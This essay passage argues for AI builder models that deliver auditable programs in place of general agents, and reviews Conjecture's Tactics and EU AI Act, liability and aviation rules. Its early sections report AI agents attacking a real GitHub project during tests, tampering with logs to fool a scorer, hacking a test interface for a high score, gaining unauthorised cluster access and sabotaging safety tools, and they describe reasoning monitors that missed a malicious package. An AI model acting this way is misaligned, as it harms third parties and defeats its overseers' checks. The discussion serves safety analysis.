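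Later that month, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the AISI test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, though how often a model attacks varies widely. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time.

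### Building software is a form of acting

All of these events happened during testing or a company's internal use, so a rule that customers may receive only delivered programs would not have prevented any of them. The rule might have removed one reason for the tests, since OpenAI runs them partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But a company that used its builder model only internally would still need to know what the model could do to the company's computers.

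It would also have to give the builder a computer to work on. A model that writes software has to run its code, read the errors, install libraries and try again, often for hours or days. The agents that translated Bun needed the compiler to show them their errors. The agents in the OpenAI and AISI tests had network connections for reasons that apply equally to a builder. OpenAI provided the package service so models could install software, and AISI allowed internet access so agents could download tools.

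Unlike a builder, the models in these tests were told to break into something. Anthropic therefore thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but some evidence suggests otherwise. During its investigation, OpenAI found an agent that had been given the ordinary programming task of recreating a software package. The agent broke into the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied it and received a high score. The false police tip didn't come from an assignment to attack anyone either.

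A builder can also be given a task it can't solve, which seems to have caused much of the trouble at OpenAI. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A builder might get a specification that no program can meet because it contains a hidden contradiction. If the builder's training rewarded only success, it has a reason to look for some other way to get the work accepted. OpenAI now rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping or asking for clarification.

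The strategy reduces how much agents act. An insurer with 134,000 claims a year would start a general agent 134,000 times, while writing a claims program might take a few hundred runs of the builder, which people can examine much more closely. But each builder run gives a model far more freedom than settling a claim requires, so the danger probably falls much less than the number of runs.

### Risks that remain after the program is finished

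The builder may do harm while it works, and it may also plant flaws in the program. Readable code can hide such flaws, as the discussion of Skalse's proposal showed. In the AISI case, an agent actually tried to get malicious code past a reviewer. It was apparently trying to finish its test rather than pursue some larger plan, but the code would have been just as harmful if the maintainer had accepted it.

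Cheating on programming tasks may lead to sabotage. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model later sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to.

AI reviewers can help, but a builder's explanations may mislead them. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. In the Bun rewrite, the reviewing agents saw the code without the writer's reasoning, which seems a sensible precaution. The reasoning is still worth reading, because OpenAI found that similar monitors were very good at spotting OpenAI's own incident in retrospect. It is probably safest to have one reviewer read only the code and another read both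 the code and the reasoning.

Somebody could also steal the builder model. The thief would then have a general agent and could ignore any rule that the builder deliver only programs. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI has since isolated the model mainly responsible and is tightening access to its models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy.

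Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense, and that in May they tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the kind of access to internal systems that its employees have. This should improve oversight, but it also gives attackers more accounts to target.

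Finally, people can order harmful software. A program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom is narrow, and it could come with a valid proof that it encrypts every file, so somebody still has to refuse the order. A developer can limit who uses the builder, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners, but this also keeps out many people with legitimate projects. If a harmful order gets through, cutting off the customer won't help much, because the customer already has the program and can copy it.

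### What the precautions cost

A checked proof removes the need to trust the builder, but only for the property the proof covers. It doesn't restrict what the builder does while searching for the proof.

The proof checker also has to run on a machine the builder can't reach, because the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with the logs to fool the scorer. This takes little extra work, since the builder can practice with its own copy of the checker and people can run the final check elsewhere. The method's greater limitation is that it excludes tasks nobody can specify. The proven program may also do less than the one it replaces. The HACMS quadcopter, for example, lost part of its satellite navigation.

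Small models can already write proofs about short programs, as Haiku 5.5 did in a test by Serbanuta and colleagues, so some verified programs may not need a leading model to build them. But on larger projects, a weaker builder would probably fail more often and need more help from people, whose labor is already the main expense.

A small model isn't necessarily well behaved either, as the police tip shows. The newer models in Anthropic's tests misbehaved less often than Mythos 5, which suggests training matters at least as much as size. A weaker builder is useful mainly because it can do less damage when it misbehaves.

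**The builder would have no network access.** Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be cut off, but they could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Isolating the builder means removing such indirect connections too. Staff would copy the necessary libraries onto the builder's machine beforehand and copy the finished program off it afterward.

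This would make little difference for some programs. In Epoch AI's tests, models rebuilt gotree without internet access. It would be a greater drawback for a program that depends on an online service, such as a bank's payment system, because the builder would have to test against an imitation of the service. Any mistake in the imitation might appear only after delivery. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback in October, when it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the company dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

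If builders stayed in laboratories and customers received only the finished programs, society would have to guard a few laboratories instead of every office that runs a powerful agent. Customers would lose some speed and privacy, because they would have to send their code and records to the laboratory and wait for each repair. The developer would also give up selling access to its best model.

So far, though, laboratories have guarded their own tests less carefully than their products. OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards in its customers' versions. When the company later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case, by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging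 Face. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, but they suggest a laboratory could have stopped the attack with tools it already had. Using those tools everywhere takes computing and staff time, and OpenAI reports that its response to the incident has caused significant cost and delays to its research.

Monitoring also has to be quick. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, or the police tip of July 18 until September 28. By then a builder could have finished many programs, and customers could have been using them for months.

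There may also be more than a few places to guard. Anthropic's four incidents happened in environments built by another company, and AISI's happened at a government institute. A plan to keep builders in laboratories would have to cover all such partners. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A builder's environment should meet the same standard for as long as the builder keeps working, including after delivery, because programs need repairs and new versions.

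## Conjecture's bounded software and what AI developers are paid for

The company that owns a builder model decides how closely to guard it and whether to sell programs, agents or something in between. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, tried to sell something in between. Its software divides a task into steps that people can read, and calls a language model only in the steps that need one.

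The idea of bounded software comes from Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which proposed AI systems whose abilities have known limits. The company thought these would be much easier to build than an unlimited system with good values. The systems should reason as people do, so a chess program should be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Each step can use ordinary code or a neural network, without copying the brain, provided it gives the results human reasoning would give and does nothing unexpected in the background.

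Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most neural networks and much human intuition. It says developers should use as little Magic as they can and record where they use it, a practice it compares to the "unsafe" label in Rust. An auditor could find the opaque parts of Conjecture's software by searching for calls to a model.

Conjecture wanted its systems to have roughly human-level abilities because laws and workplaces are already designed for that level. It proposed a test: if an organization replaces one of its people with such a system, the organization should work much as before. The test makes sense for a system that replaces one clerk, but it's less reassuring for a million copies, which could overwhelm a court with plausible lawsuits even if no copy is more capable than a person.

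Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes how the company would build these systems. It would use language models sparingly, train them for specific tasks, and build no autonomous agents. Developers would collect reliable routines in a library, and a person would supervise a system that builds new ones on request. This is close to Drexler's service that develops other services, but also requires that users can read and edit the steps.

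### Treating AI as software

Leahy and Alfour (2024) turned the proposal into an engineering plan in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They argue that people want AI for jobs they could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but can't yet write as ordinary code. They call the instructions for such jobs "cognitive programs" and think engineers should develop, test and maintain them like other software.

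To show what goes wrong otherwise, they retell an anonymous online account of the code behind Oracle's database, which was supposedly so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests, which took days. They think neural networks are worse, because engineers can't even test the parts separately. If an insurance claims program has separate steps for reading a letter, looking up the policy and calculating the payment, engineers can repair the first step without changing the other two. If a single network does all three steps, retraining it to read letters better may also change the payments it calculates.

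Conjecture's plan has five phases. The first was Tactics, a service that runs small programs containing model calls. The second was a programming language called CTAC, which Conjecture described as an early proof of concept. Conjecture wanted CTAC to include a command that undoes everything a failed step has changed, and another that turns a record of what the model did into a reusable program. The second command would gradually replace an agent's improvised steps with fixed ones.

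The third phase was to combine many small programs without losing track of them. People could review a program before it runs, watch it and interrupt it while it runs, or study the record afterward. Leahy and Alfour looked at the functions the Minecraft agent Voyager had written for itself. Early ones had sensible names like "craftChest", but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Each function is readable, but a library that gains a new one for every variation of a task soon becomes too large to audit.

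Some abilities, such as writing in a particular style, can't be written as readable steps. The fourth phase was therefore to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what else it learned from each. Ideally, developers would start with a model that knows general patterns but no facts, though Leahy and Alfour said they couldn't afford to train one. In the last phase, programs built this way would emulate human reasoning on large problems.

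### A word game made of separate steps

*Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024) describes a small working example, a web game in which players combine two words to get a third and try to reach "house" in as few combinations as possible. When a player submits two words, the program does the following:

1. If the player is new, it stores fire, water, earth and wind as the words the player has discovered.
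2. It checks that the player has discovered both submitted words, and refuses the request if not.
3. It looks for a stored answer to that pair.
4. If there is none, it asks a language model for a word between the two in meaning, and stores the answer.
5. It adds the answer to the player's discovered words and returns it.

Only the fourth step uses a model. When Alfour tried earth and wind, the model answered "dust". Nobody can say exactly why, but in a game this hardly matters, and the surrounding code limits what the model can affect. The second step is meant to prevent cheating. It also keeps players from typing instructions to the model, such as a request to answer "house".

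The code takes only a few minutes to read, and it contains mistakes. If the second word is undiscovered, the error message shows the first word instead. The program also stores fire with water separately from water with fire, so the same two words can give different results depending on their order. The line that saves a new answer uses a variable that no other line sets, so the program saves nothing useful unless the language sets that variable automatically. These are small faults in a demonstration, and Alfour evidently missed them. They show that mistakes are much easier to find in the readable steps than in the model's choice of words.

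Alfour stores the answers because calling the model is slower and more expensive than looking up a stored answer, and because giving two players different answers to the same pair would be unfair. A thousand words make a million ordered pairs. If the storage works, the developer pays for each pair about once, however many people play. The table of stored answers gradually becomes a delivered program, and the model handles only the pairs that nobody has tried.

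### Who is responsible for a rule

Leahy and Alfour also make a political argument for simple code. Suppose Facebook ranked posts with handwritten rules, and someone added a line that made users from an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and everyone else could show they had no part in it. If a neural network had the same effect, there would be no such line, and the company could blame "the algorithm". Leahy and Alfour expect people to be more careful when others can trace a decision to them.

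The example is convincing for a rule whose purpose is clear from the code. But a programmer could get much the same result by lowering the rank of posts from certain postal districts, and a reader might not see why those districts were on the list. Investigators would then have to compare how the program treats different groups, which they can also do with a neural network. Readable code still helps once they find a difference, because they can ask who chose the districts.

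Authorship is also less clear when a builder model writes the code. The project's history will show which model wrote a line, so responsibility falls on whoever approved it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people increasingly approved changes without comment. An owner could require a named person to sign for every rule. That would establish who is responsible, but it would add very little scrutiny if that person signed hundreds of rules a day without reading them.

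A company that expects lawsuits may prefer a system in which nobody can find an incriminating line of code. Leahy and Alfour give the public a good reason to want readable software, but whether that reason also applies to the company depends on liability rules.

### Objections to the design

Conjecture conceded that its approach would be a slower way to reach general AI. It compared AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialized human work and was far weaker. Ngo and Shah raised the same objection to Drexler's services. Conjecture answered that the slower way is much safer and that the design is meant to limit ability. That may persuade a government, but a customer comparing two products will want to know how much worse the limited one is. AI labor has since made the specialized work cheaper, which helps somewhat.

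The model calls are a more basic problem. A developer could write a workflow with one step, "decide this claim", and everything that matters would happen inside the model. Dividing the decision into twenty steps is better only if people can check what each step passes to the next. Conjecture's rule about using little Magic should help, but the company gave no measure of how much is too much. Because its software relies on model calls, it also doesn't meet the standard of a delivered program that works without any model. Its safety depends on what the surrounding code permits, as with the insulin pump that has a network inside.

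Errors can also build up along a chain of steps. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chain is right only about 82% of the time. Checks between steps can catch some errors, such as a payment larger than the policy allows. A single general agent that misreads something may later notice that the story doesn't make sense and correct itself, but a fixed sequence can do this only if someone planned for it.

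Conjecture wrote that its proposal only makes it possible to avoid disaster, and that a malicious or careless user could still cause one. The 2024 roadmap also assumes that the world chooses not to rush toward superintelligence.

### What became of Tactics

Tactics was still in an early test version in December 2024. In August 2025, Conjecture said on its product page, *Tactics*, that it was looking for new partners and was already building custom systems with selected businesses, which it didn't name. In August 2026, the list of latest articles on its website contained nothing newer than December 2024.

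In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

Little financial information is available on Conjecture. Endole's company data page, *Conjecture Ltd*, lists 21 employees at the end of 2024, four fewer than a year earlier. Cash fell by £4.8 million that year to £2.86 million, which would have lasted about seven months at the same rate, so the company presumably cut its spending or brought in money to continue into 2026. Liabilities fell from about £21 million to under £0.4 million in the same year, possibly because investors exchanged loans for shares. The page doesn't give turnover, so these figures can't show whether Tactics earned anything.

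This doesn't show whether the market wants bounded software. The company was small, its product was new, and its founder moved into policy work. Without sales figures or a test of Tactics against an ordinary agent, outsiders can't judge the idea separately from how the company fared. Even a clear commercial failure would be little evidence about programs that call no model, because Conjecture's product did call models.

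### What a laboratory earns from a program

AI laboratories commonly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so they earn money each time an agent runs, but a delivered program may run for years without calling a model. In the invented insurance example from the break-even calculation, an insurer with 134,000 claims a year would spend $268,000 over four years by paying an agent $0.50 per claim. If the insurer instead paid $20,000 for a builder model to write a program and sent the hardest 5% of claims to an agent, the laboratory would receive about $33,400 over the same period, an eighth as much, plus payment for any AI work on upkeep.

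The laboratory could charge a yearly license fee for the program, but this insurer would save only about $23,000 a year by switching, because it also has to pay people to specify, audit and maintain the program. Even if the laboratory took the entire saving, it would receive less than half of its previous revenue from the agent.

At ten times the volume, specifying and auditing cost hardly any more, so a fee equal to the whole saving would bring the laboratory's income to about 95% of what it would earn from the agent, with much less computing. In principle, then, a laboratory could profit greatly from programs that do an enormous amount of work. But a rival's builder model could write a similar program for $20,000, which would push the fee down. A laboratory can more easily keep charging for an agent, since the customer needs the model every day.

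Three circumstances weaken the laboratory's reason to favor agents. If it has more customers than computing capacity, it can sell the capacity freed by a program to another customer. If customers pay a fixed subscription, each agent run costs the laboratory money, so it saves money when the agent writes a script instead of repeating the work. Some programs, such as Google's scheduling rule, do jobs that nobody would hire an agent to do, so writing them takes no business away from agents.

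Laboratories also can't easily stop customers from choosing a program, because they already sell coding agents that can write the software to replace a daily agent run. The incentive is more likely to affect what laboratories promote and improve. A company paid by usage has a clear reason to make agents better at claims, but a weaker one to build tools that show customers which claims don't need an agent.

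### Customers who want predictable software

Customers create the opposite incentive when they want to know in advance what a task will cost and what the software will do. Alfour's reasons for storing answers apply to businesses too. An insurer that pays two identical claims differently has to explain why, and a bill that depends on how long a model reasons is hard to budget for.

Some developers have responded by fixing the plan in advance and leaving the work to models. Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026), a talk from its developer event, presents a research assistant built this way. One component writes a plan in a limited programming language, another interprets it, and several models carry out the tasks. The language can leave out features such as endless loops, which lets people or tools establish more about a plan before it runs.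 The design suits an AI lab's interests because the customer gets a plan that others can inspect and still pays for model calls.

GitHub Next's reusable functions and Google's scheduling rule go further toward fixed code. But neither is evidence of how often firms replace working agents with fixed code, because GitHub Next has only made a proposal and Google never used an agent for scheduling.

Broad figures for revenue or adoption wouldn't show which approach is winning either. A firm that uses a coding agent once to write a payroll program and a firm whose agent handles the payroll every month both count as adopters, and both add to the laboratory's revenue. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask firms what happens after the code is finished and how many of their routine tasks still call a model.

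### Where companies will put their AI labor

Many plans for making advanced AI safe assume that companies will assign large numbers of AI workers to safety research. Skeptics reply that companies already employ many capable human researchers but put only a small minority on safety. If competition makes that seem sensible now, it probably still will when the researchers are AI systems, because the nearest rival may be only months behind. Companies could answer that they will change priorities once their models become dangerous, but skeptics would find this easier to believe if the companies had already begun to change.

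A constant share might still be enough. If 5% of a company's research labor goes to safety and AI multiplies all of its labor by 100, safety gets five times as much labor as the whole company had before. But labor on more powerful models would also grow a hundredfold, so the result depends on which kind of work is harder to speed up. Research on new models may run short of computing power first, which would help safety keep up.

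Customers will pay for bounded software, which gives it an advantage over safety research. If an insurer orders a claims program, a laboratory has a commercial reason to build it and doesn't have to divert labor out of concern for the public. The insurer has much less reason to pay for a better proof checker, or for a specification that its competitors could use for free. The staffing argument is strongest for this shared work, because a laboratory would have to take people and computing away from its next model to do it.

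## What existing law rewards

A company might also choose a program over a general agent to reduce legal duties. For example, a bank that lends to private customers could have a general agent read each application and decide, or it could use a program that a builder model wrote and outside auditors checked. If the program spared the bank or its supplier some legal duties, the savings would help pay for the audit.

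The European Union's AI Act imposes extensive duties on credit scoring, but only if an "AI system" does the scoring. The general agent clearly qualifies as one, but it is much less clear whether the program does.

### Whether the program is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". An AI wrote the rules in the bank's program, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply. But to count as an AI system, the program would still have to infer how to generate its outputs.

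The EU's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) don't mention programs written by AI. They also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Whether the bank's program counts as an AI system is therefore open to interpretation, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The argument for calling the software an AI system is that, under the guidelines, inference can happen during development and need not continue once the system is in use. The guidelines exclude "basic data processing" by fixed human-programmed rules, but only if no learning, reasoning or modelling occurs at any stage of the system's life. A builder model that studied thousands of old loans and worked out rules for new ones would have done all three.

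The argument against counting the program as AI is that it is a separate system from the builder and only carries out rules the builder inferred. If using an AI programmer were enough, a large share of new software would count as AI, including payroll programs, yet the Act is meant to exclude traditional software. "Defined" could also mean "decided" rather than "typed". If the bank's credit committee writes a lending policy and the builder only translates it into code, people have arguably defined every rule.

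Where the rules came from therefore probably matters more than who wrote the code. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) grades systems by how much data shaped them, using credit scorecards as the example. One scorecard gives an applicant 8 points for no late payments, −13 for one and −29 for two or more. A monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 adds −3. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once therefore scores −16.

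Anyone can read this scorecard, but it doesn't show where the 8 and the −13 came from. The levels below come from Poretschkin's framework, which covers ordinary learning algorithms. Placing a builder model at level 3 extends that framework.

| How the scorecard came about | Level | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank staff chose every number | 0 | Probably not |
| A fixed formula fitted the points to past loans | 1 | Disputed |
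| An algorithm also selected which listed facts to use | 2 | Unsettled |
| A builder model worked out its own rules from past loans | 3 | Probably |
| A neural network learned its own way to describe applicants | 4 | Yes |

Two identical programs could therefore have different legal status. A bank relying on the exclusion would have to keep records of how the builder arrived at each rule, because an auditor couldn't tell this from the code.

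Level 1 matters to banks, which often use logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such points to past loans. The Commission's guidelines seem to exclude it from the Act, but the passage is muddled. It concerns systems that improve or speed up such methods, and it treats these systems as able to infer without going beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that this contradicts the recital, in which the ability to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the draft, predicted that the exclusion could take many credit-scoring systems out of the Act, but warned that regulators and courts might not follow it.

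If the exclusion holds, a bank has a strong reason to choose a scorecard over an agent. But the Commission's reason for the exclusion has little to do with auditing. Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system is basic enough to be excluded. A new kind of program written by AI would lack that history even if it were easier to read.

The Act can also cover software whose rules were written entirely by people. Recital 12 counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and the European Commission's guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. Skalse's medical adviser might therefore be an AI system even if doctors had written every rule. But the guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI. Similarly, they list search methods as AI but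 exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a handwritten formula.

Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”* objects that "logic-based" is not a useful test because all computer programs use logic. The 2026 amendments to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply for permission to check. This confirms that some readable programs are AI systems but doesn't identify which ones.

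### The high-risk duties

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, a 2026 paper, lists the main duties: risk management, good data, logging, technical documentation, information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. If the bank only uses the system, it is a *deployer* and has fewer duties, including an assessment of how the system may affect people's rights. If the bank has the system built for itself, it is both provider and deployer.

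Under the amended Act, these duties apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The original date for credit scoring was August 2, 2026. The amendments came into force only six days before that, on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

If the program is an AI system, every duty on the list still applies, but being readable makes several of them easier to meet. Engineers can document a scorecard in a few pages, and the log of a decision needs only the applicant's details and the program's version. Human oversight is more effective when the overseer can see why the program refused someone. If the bank used the agent instead, it would have to test how the agent responds to many kinds of applicant, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the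 model.

The AI Act doesn't formally reward a bank for getting an outside audit, though. It lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so a bank that pays independent auditors is in the same legal position as one that doesn't. The international law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that existing financial rules already strictly limit how banks use such models, so a program outside the Act would still be regulated.

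The choice matters more in determining who counts as the provider. Suppliers usually market general agents for almost any task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes treating such an agent as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent assessing loans. If the supplier did exclude loans properly and the bank used the agent for them anyway, the bank could become the provider and take on all the provider's duties for a model it can't inspect. The supplier of a loan program can hardly claim that it didn't intend the program for loans, so the bank is less likely to become the provider by accident.

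The law's timing also favors a fixed program. A system in use before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. A loan program could run unchanged for years, whereas an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. Nobody has yet settled how large a change must be to end the exemption, but a new model is more likely to count than a corrected typo. The rule has a drawback for safety, because it also gives the bank a reason to put off improving an old program.

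### Dividing the work between a model and a program

The bank may be able to use both a language model and a readable program. The model could copy the applicant's income from a payslip into a form, and the program could then decide the application.

The Act exempts AI that performs only a "narrow procedural task", provided it doesn't profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on benefits. This system qualifies because the official has to review the relevant information before deciding. By analogy, the payslip reader might be exempt. If it is, and the program isn't an AI system, the bank would have automated its lending without any high-risk system.

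This is an interpretation, and a cautious bank wouldn't rely on it. No official checks the payslip reader's output before the program uses it, so a misread income leads directly to a wrong decision. Poretschkin also argues that the whole chain of processing has to be considered, and a regulator who agreed could treat the reader and the program as a single AI system. Having an employee check the extracted figures would improve the bank's position, but it would bring back some of the labor the bank wanted to save.

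The cases the program can't handle are a bigger problem. Suppose it passes 5% of applications to a general agent. That agent would still be a high-risk system, because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. The bank or its supplier would need documentation, logs, tests and oversight for it, and most of that work would be the same as if the agent handled every application. The program therefore has a much smaller legal advantage if it relies on an agent for unusual cases than if it passes them to a clerk.

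The Commission's other draft exceptions depend on what a system is for, not how it works, so they give a bank no reason to prefer a readable program. Travel loans, for instance, aren't an essential service, so an agent that only assesses them wouldn't be high-risk even if it were unreadable. Nor would a system that only estimates the value of a house offered as security, or one meant mainly to detect fraud.

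### Explaining a refusal

European data protection law probably gives the bank a better reason. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough.

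With the scorecard, the bank can tell the applicant who scored −16 that the late payment took 21 points off a score that would otherwise have been 5. A general agent can also write a clear letter, but nobody can confirm that the reasons in it produced the decision. American lenders have a similar duty to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

Here the law rewards something close to auditability, but the reward is limited because each explanation has to cover only one decision. A program with ten thousand rules could produce a sound explanation of each refusal without anyone understanding the whole program. A bank can also argue that other techniques explain an opaque model well enough, so the duty to explain refusals makes readable programs more convenient but doesn't require them.

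### Liability and cybersecurity for ordinary software

Two other EU laws apply whether or not the program is AI. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

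The directive makes almost no difference to the loan decision itself. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but a wrongful refusal normally causes only financial loss, which the directive leaves to other laws. It doesn't cover discrimination alone either. The bank and its supplier therefore face very little product liability, and about the same amount for the agent as for the program.

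The directive matters much more for a product like the insulin pump described earlier. If a patient receives an overdose and sues, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker doesn't. It can also presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult for the patient. A maker with readable dosing code is better able to answer such a claim than one with only a neural network. A proof that the dose never exceeds a fixed maximum would also help, unless the maximum was too high. But as with Leahy and Alfour's Facebook ranking rule, readable code can also help the patient, whose lawyers may find the line that doubled the dose.

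The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must also design products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, generally for at least five years.

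These duties could make the program more burdensome than the agent. A program sold to the bank to install on its own computers is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. A general agent that the bank uses through the cloud usually isn't, unless it forms part of a product, although other security rules may apply to its supplier. If the bank writes the program for its own use and never sells it, the Act doesn't apply, but EU rules on banks' computer systems do.

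Five years of updates is also longer than the four years the claims program was supposed to last in the break-even example, so a supplier would have to charge for more upkeep. Verified code should need fewer repairs and give the supplier fewer vulnerabilities to report, but a formal proof doesn't exempt the supplier from any of the duties.

### What a proof earns in aviation

Aviation regulators give proof a defined role. They accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst result a failure could have. Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and the lowest level has none.

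Many of the objectives concern testing. At level A, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Say the bank's program had to meet this standard, and it approved a loan only when the applicant had a job, a sufficient income and no late payments. Four tests would be enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the program approves the loan. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the program refuses. Ten such conditions would take 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

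DO-333, a supplement on formal methods published with the standard in 2011, lets a proof replace some of this testing. If engineers prove that a routine meets its detailed requirements for every permitted input, they can omit the tests of those requirements on chosen inputs. Airbus and Dassault Aviation had already used proofs this way on some of their software, so the supplement made an existing practice easier for others to adopt.

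Besides producing a valid proof, the engineers must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and must state and defend their assumptions. Because they skipped tests that might have revealed leftover code, they must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing unintended. They still run tests on the real computer, since the proof might not hold for the compiled program or the hardware. These conditions address most of the problems found in AI-written proofs, including weak specifications and faults in the tools or hardware the proof relies on.

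The standard also requires a tool that writes code to get its own approval, called qualification, only if engineers use it to skip checks on the code. If they check its output as thoroughly as they would check a person's work, the tool needs no qualification. Read literally, this would let engineers use a builder model to write flight software without having to trust the model. The proof checker would need qualification, because the engineers would rely on it to skip tests. This reading is not established practice for AI-written software, and regulators might well add conditions.

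Learned components fit this system badly. DO-178C requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a neural network's behavior comes from learned weights that don't correspond to any requirement. The tests for conditions are also less informative. A simple network performs the same multiplications for every input, so one test may execute every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs. Regulators are developing separate guidance for such components, with requirements for the training data and the learning process. Until that guidance is established, manufacturers have a strong reason to use readable code wherever it can do the job.

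In aviation, a manufacturer that supplies a proof can skip specific work it would otherwise have to pay for. The bank could prove that its program's decision never depends on an applicant's recorded ethnicity, and the proof would be good evidence in its technical file. But no rule lists the tests or documents the bank may then leave out, so it can't estimate in advance how much the proof will save.

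This is partly because aviation authorities approve the finished aircraft before anyone flies in it, and they have agreed for decades on what its software must do. Lenders don't agree on what makes a loan decision right. The law could reward a proof that software meets a narrow requirement, such as applying a legal interest limit correctly, much sooner than a proof that it judges borrowers well.

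### Rules for the company that trains the builder

Several recent American measures apply to AI developers instead of banks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

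If a laboratory's model is large enough, this law gives the laboratory the same duties whether it sells the bank an agent or keeps the model in-house and sells the bank a program. The bank has no duties under this law because it didn't train the model.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have come closer to regulating finished systems. Private bodies supervised by the state would have certified AI models or applications, and certification would have given developers an advantage in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A certified application could have been narrow, but this version didn't single out readable or proven software. A customer whom the bank wrongly refused would also rarely have had an injury or property damage claim.

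The White House accord of September 2026 also applies to how companies govern themselves, whether they sell agents or programs. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which is voluntary. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor examines the developer, so the bank would still have to pay someone else to examine the loan program.

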